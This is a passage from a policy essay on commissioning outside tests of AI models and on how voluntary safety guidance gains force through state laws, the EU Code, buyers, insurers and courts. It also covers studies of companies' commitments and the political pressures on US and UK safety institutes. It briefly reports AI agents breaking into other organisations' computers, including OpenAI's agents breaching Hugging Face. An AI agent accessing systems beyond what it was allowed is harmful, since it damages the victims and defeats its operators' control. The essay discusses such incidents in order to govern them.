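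The contract should also allow the evaluator to conclude that it had too little evidence. Otherwise, the evaluator might feel obliged to give a verdict that its evidence doesn't support. This option matters most to a firm that adapted a model through an API, because the model's supplier may refuse to answer the evaluator's questions.

### Step 6: plan a retest

The result applies to version 3.2 and the conditions in the claim. The firm should decide in advance which changes require a new test, such as a different underlying model, more fine-tuning, a new tool or a new group of users. After smaller changes, staff can repeat the in-house tests and call the evaluator if the results get worse.

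The evaluator should also retest the assistant after a correction and look for new faults on related topics. If the firm fine-tunes the assistant to be more careful about gas valves, its advice about flues might get worse. The evaluator should hold back some of its questions for the retest.

The firm should ask for the price of a retest before it compares bids. Suppose Birch charges £6,000 to repeat its test and Ash charges the full £28,000 each time. If the firm updates the assistant three times in a year and retests it after each update, it will pay Birch £70,000 for all four tests and Ash £112,000. Ash looked cheaper in the table because the price row covered only the first test.

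### Should small firms have lighter duties?

The main argument for lighter duties is that a test costs about the same whoever buys it. If the boiler firm spends £60,000 a year on each employee, Birch's first test costs 2.9% of its payroll. For a company with 3,000 employees at the same average cost, the test would cost about 0.03% of payroll. If every developer had to buy the same tests, some small firms would leave the market and their customers would have to buy from larger competitors.

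A developer's number of employees is a poor guide to how much testing its model needs. Bad advice about a carbon monoxide leak is just as dangerous when it comes from a small company's model. A small company can also have a risky model, especially if it has fine-tuned a powerful one and weakened its safeguards.

In its draft guidance on misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote that practices may vary with "the size and resources of the developer", and elsewhere that they should be proportionate to the risks. It did not explain what a small developer with a dangerous model should do when these principles conflict.

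The EU Code handles the conflict better. Small signatories may give less detail in their reports to the AI Office, to the extent that their size and capacity require it. But they must meet the same standard for acceptable risk as other signatories, and must arrange outside evaluation unless one of the same exceptions applies. The drawback of shorter reports is that they give the AI Office less information for spotting mistakes.

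Some rules use the size of the model or developer to decide who is covered. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years, and wanted the Commission to consider thresholds based on capabilities too. In the United States, an Illinois law will require annual outside audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers. These limits are easy to apply and spare most small firms, but they can miss a small firm that adapts a powerful model for a dangerous use.

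Lowering the price for small firms would be fairer than lowering the standard of testing. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a common fund with fees that rise with company size. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could negotiate access to models on behalf of independent evaluators and temporarily take on some of their legal liability. For the boiler firm, a £30,000 subsidy would reduce the cost of Birch's first test to £22,000 without removing any questions about gas valves.

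## What gives voluntary guidance its force?

UK AISI and CAISI cannot punish a company that ignores their advice, but others can give that advice force. A legislature can refer to it in a law, and a regulator can accept it as evidence that a company meets a legal duty. A customer can refuse to buy from a company that doesn't follow it. An insurer or business partner can write it into a contract, and a court can use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

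The American practices of October 2026 recommend that developers keep timestamped, tamper-resistant logs of what their AI agents do. The table shows how each route could affect a developer that doesn't keep them.

| Who adopts the recommendation | What could happen to a developer without logs | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature | The state fines it | Partial: California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 refer to standards in general |
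| A regulator | It has to prove in some other way that it meets its legal duties | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| A buyer | It loses the sale | US defence contracts, for cybersecurity; only a proposal for AI testing in the UK |
| An insurer or business partner | It pays more, loses cover or breaks a contract | Predicted |
| A court | It has to explain why it was careful enough without them | An Ohio law on data breaches; predicted for AI agents |

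### When a law refers to guidance

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that train very large models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the framework must describe how the company "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

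This duty is weak, because under the law's wording a company could probably comply by explaining that it uses very few of these standards. A summary by the Governor of California (2025) makes the duty sound stronger by saying that companies must describe how they have incorporated the standards. The law also doesn't define "national standards", so it is unclear whether a NIST draft such as AI 800-1 counts.

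SB 53 has more force once a company has made commitments in its framework, because the company must then keep them. If a company commits to tamper-resistant logs and doesn't keep them, California's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The federal recommendation on logs remains optional for a company whose framework doesn't include them.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can avoid most of the risk of a penalty by writing "we may keep logs where appropriate" instead of "we will keep logs for a year." The law makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly, since a company must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. But a penalty of one million dollars is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and a smaller share for the rest.

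Illinois's governor signed SB 315, an AI safety law, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such state law, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an independent audit every year. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

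The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes how an audit would work, though the signed law may differ in detail. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can require that this happen on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

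An auditor in Illinois would therefore discover if a developer had promised to keep logs and failed to do so. But the audit covers the duties in the Act, which include following a framework that the developer wrote itself, so it would not establish whether a developer that promised very little should have promised more.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the Illinois Senate's version of SB 315 names an AI safety institute. In both states the attorney general enforces the law, and institutes can influence it only indirectly, by writing guidance that companies choose to put in their frameworks. Illinois also expects auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which could one day include an institute's advice on testing.

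### When a regulator accepts guidance as evidence

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A developer can sign the Code of Practice to show that it meets these duties (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Signatories must then give the AI Office a framework that satisfies the Code's criteria for managing risk.

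A developer that refuses to sign the Code still has to comply with the Act and must find another way to show that it does. Signing gives a developer a known list of tasks, so it doesn't have to guess what the regulator wants. A signature doesn't protect a developer that ignores the Code, because the AI Office can still ask for information and evaluate its models.

The AI Office has a much larger role here than UK AISI or CAISSI has under any of the American laws. It receives the frameworks and is part of the body that can impose fines. But the Code does not make every institute's guidance binding. For example, a developer could follow the Code without using the UK's template for testing safeguards if another method met the same criteria.

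California has a narrower version of this route, for incident reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to California's own reporting rules. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document. California treats the developer as complying with the state's rules while it does so, but failing to follow the document breaks state law. A voluntary federal document would bind every developer that had opted into it, even though the agency that wrote it could not enforce it.

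The October 2026 practices look like a poor candidate for designation. A designated document must set reporting standards about as strict as California's, which give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The federal practices include only voluntary reports, made after a developer has met its legal duties. Illinois's standard would be even harder to meet, because under the Senate's version of SB 315 a designated document must also require independent audits.

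### Buyers, insurers and courts

A large buyer can make advice binding, as the US Defense Department has done with NIST's cybersecurity guidance. The department requires many of its contractors to follow the recommendations in NIST's Special Publication 800-171 for protecting sensitive government information. NIST doesn't have to enforce them, because a contractor that refuses can't work on those contracts.

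For AI testing in Britain, this is still only a proposal, made by Cavanaugh and Camilleri for critical infrastructure. Pressure from buyers works best when the buyer is large. A hospital group that spends millions on an AI agent could insist on tamper-resistant logs, while a dentist with two employees would have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review predict that the October 2026 practices will affect contracts, insurance and lawsuits. They expect the new definitions of "control incident" and "near-miss" to appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. They advise companies to review the notification and compensation terms in their contracts with model developers.

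An insurer, for instance, could ask whether a developer keeps tamper-resistant logs and charge more if it doesn't. If the developer falsely said it did, the insurer might later refuse to pay a claim. Insurers have good reason to ask because they bear some of the cost of an incident. But they also need to know which practices reduce losses, and they have little history of claims involving AI agents to learn from.

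The same lawyers think the practices will become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a clinic's computers, the clinic sues for negligence and the developer has no logs. The clinic could point out that three federal agencies had recommended keeping logs and that doing so would have cost little. The developer could reply that the document is voluntary and expressly not legal guidance, and that it used a different safeguard. A court could treat the document as evidence of what a careful developer does rather than as a rule, much as California courts may treat an audit under SB 813.

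A 2018 Ohio cybersecurity law, for example, gives a company sued over a data breach a defence if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Guidance can therefore protect a company that follows it from liability, as well as expose one that doesn't.

The state laws on advanced AI leave room for ordinary negligence claims. The Illinois bill gives victims no right to sue for violations of it, but its duties are in addition to those under other laws. California's law has a similar provision. A company's published framework could help a victim in a negligence case, because it records precautions that the company thought appropriate.

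### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that President Trump announced in September 2026 has none of these legal effects. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as intended, and said they would work to stop their tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways". The article mentions no role for CAISSI. Trump created a separate Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, and it reports to him and his chief of staff.

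The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quotes Trump's request for "tremendous self-policing" and notes that his administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. Without monitoring, companies get the same public credit whether they hire a strict auditor or a lenient one.

State law might give the accord a little force. Under SB 53, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If a large developer falsely claimed that an auditor had checked its controls against such risks, California could seek a penalty for the false claim, but not merely for failing to hire an auditor under the accord.

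### Do companies keep their promises?

Most studies measure only what companies publish, not whether they follow their published safety policies or follow good practices they haven't published.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 20 companies that promised, at the Seoul AI summit or later, to publish frontier AI safety policies. By December 2025, 12 had done so. All 12 policies describe safeguards for released models, and 11 cover the protection of model weights. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and in seven the company says it will try to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests. METR presents these policies alongside passages from the EU Code and SB 53. Its counts show only whether a policy covers a topic, not how well.

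Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined the wording of the same 12 companies' frameworks more closely. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria of their own, giving lower marks for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provision on each criterion from all 12 would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

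These low scores don't mean that companies disregard institutes' guidance, because Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They call the result an aspirational benchmark. The scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for each score, so readers can check whether the scores were too generous.

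They acknowledge that their method could rank companies in the wrong order on actual safety. A developer that keeps excellent logs but doesn't mention them would score lower than one that promises logs and keeps none. As an example of poor follow-through, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what companies do. The study divided eight commitments that companies made in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. It gave each of 16 companies one point for every indicator that the company's published documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

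The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. Apple had joined only in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence, while the earliest signatories had 17. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%.

The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept its promise, so it doesn't show that the company broke it. Companies may have good security reasons for keeping these measures private. Some of the 16 also do little or no model development, so the commitment hardly applied to them.

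Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments changed anything, because that would require knowing what companies would have done without them. A company that already tested its models before signing, for example, would still score a point for testing. The researchers recommended that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them, suit each company's role in the supply chain, and require public evidence, perhaps in a report after six months.

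These studies provide good evidence that companies' public promises are uneven and often vague, but none of them measures developers' compliance with an institute's guidance, such as NIST AI 800-1 or the UK's principles for testing safeguards.

Outside checks could fill this gap, but they are rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to scarce public information and the lack of standardised external audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that California might catch only fairly egregious violations without stronger outside verification. This seems right for logging, for example, because the attorney general is unlikely to learn about missing logs unless an employee reports them or an incident exposes the problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with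 Scott Singer as lead writer, is more favourable to SB 53, describing it as a first step that generates evidence for later policies, but also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

### Dependence on governments

Guidance carries less weight if readers suspect that politicians or companies can change an institute's conclusions. The American institute has had the more serious problems with political control. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A director appointed in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been running the institute as acting director.

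The White House was involved in some of these changes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House removed the April appointee, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. It also reported that the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June. Members of Congress began asking why in August.

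The center's place in government has become less clear too. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. A White House official said the plan was meant to bring the center's leadership closer to decisions on AI, after problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

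Supporters think this could give the center more influence and money. It had little influence before. According to Transformer, its tests seem to have had little effect on the government's decision to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. The reports don't show that anyone has altered a finding, but the halt to publication makes any alteration much harder for outsiders to detect. If the center publishes only guidance, readers also can't see the test results behind its advice.

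The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's according to the Associated Press and closer to a sixth according to Transformer. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a bill that would write the center into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money, which suggests that at least one large developer sees value in government testing. But OpenAI is not a neutral adviser on how the center should work, because it will be tested itself.

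### The interruption of UK access

UK AISI has more money and staff, but it relies on American companies for the models it tests. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days.

This is the interval between the two press reports they cite, from 24 September to 11 October, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. The Indian Express noted that British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. In September the institute had written that Anthropic was not allowing any organisation outside the United States to use one new model, Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's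 Gemini 4 Argon.

Even a 17-day interruption matters because it is longer than the institute planned for its initial automated tests and could use up all the time between a developer's offer of access and the model's release. The episode also showed that a developer's willingness to cooperate is not enough, because its own government can ask it to stop. Narayan acknowledged that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

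### Should institutes have legal powers?

The main argument for statutory powers is that companies can withdraw voluntary access when it is most useful. A company with a worrying test result has more reason to keep outsiders away than a company with a good one. Wang and colleagues also point out that, without penalties, companies may decline to take part, follow only some recommendations, or claim to follow advice that they ignore. A careful company then takes on burdens that its competitors avoid.

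American car safety regulation offers a possible model. The Associated Press describes how a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. A carmaker can't prevent publication by withdrawing its cooperation. But crash tests measure a well-understood danger, while testers of AI agents still disagree about what to measure.

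Supporters of voluntary guidance argue that it is faster and more flexible than legislation. The federal agencies published their incident practices in October 2026, about three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, while Illinois's audits will begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law. Wang and colleagues note that companies can use voluntary measures to try different methods and to follow one approach in several countries, whatever local laws require.

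Guidance can also cover events that a law leaves out. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may fall outside that definition, but it counts as a control incident under the federal guidance.

Cooperation is harder to assess. Developers may speak more openly to an institute that can't fine them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Voluntary testing can therefore be useful, but nobody knows whether the same companies would have shared more or less under a legal duty.

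These arguments apply differently to different powers. A law that fixed the details of every test would soon be out of date, but a law requiring developers to give an institute access before release would leave the institute free to change its methods. Fines are the greatest threat to open discussion, but a body other than the institute can impose them, as the attorneys general do in California and Illinois. The best case is therefore for a legal right to test the most capable models and a duty to publish the results, except for dangerous details, while advice on how to test remains voluntary.

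Such powers would not solve every problem. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if a developer's own government told it to withhold the model, the developer might delay its British release instead. Access is not the main difficulty in the United States, where Transformer reported that the center was still testing models after it stopped publishing. Writing the center into law with a larger budget would make it harder to close, but the White House could still block its reports unless the law also protected its right to publish them.
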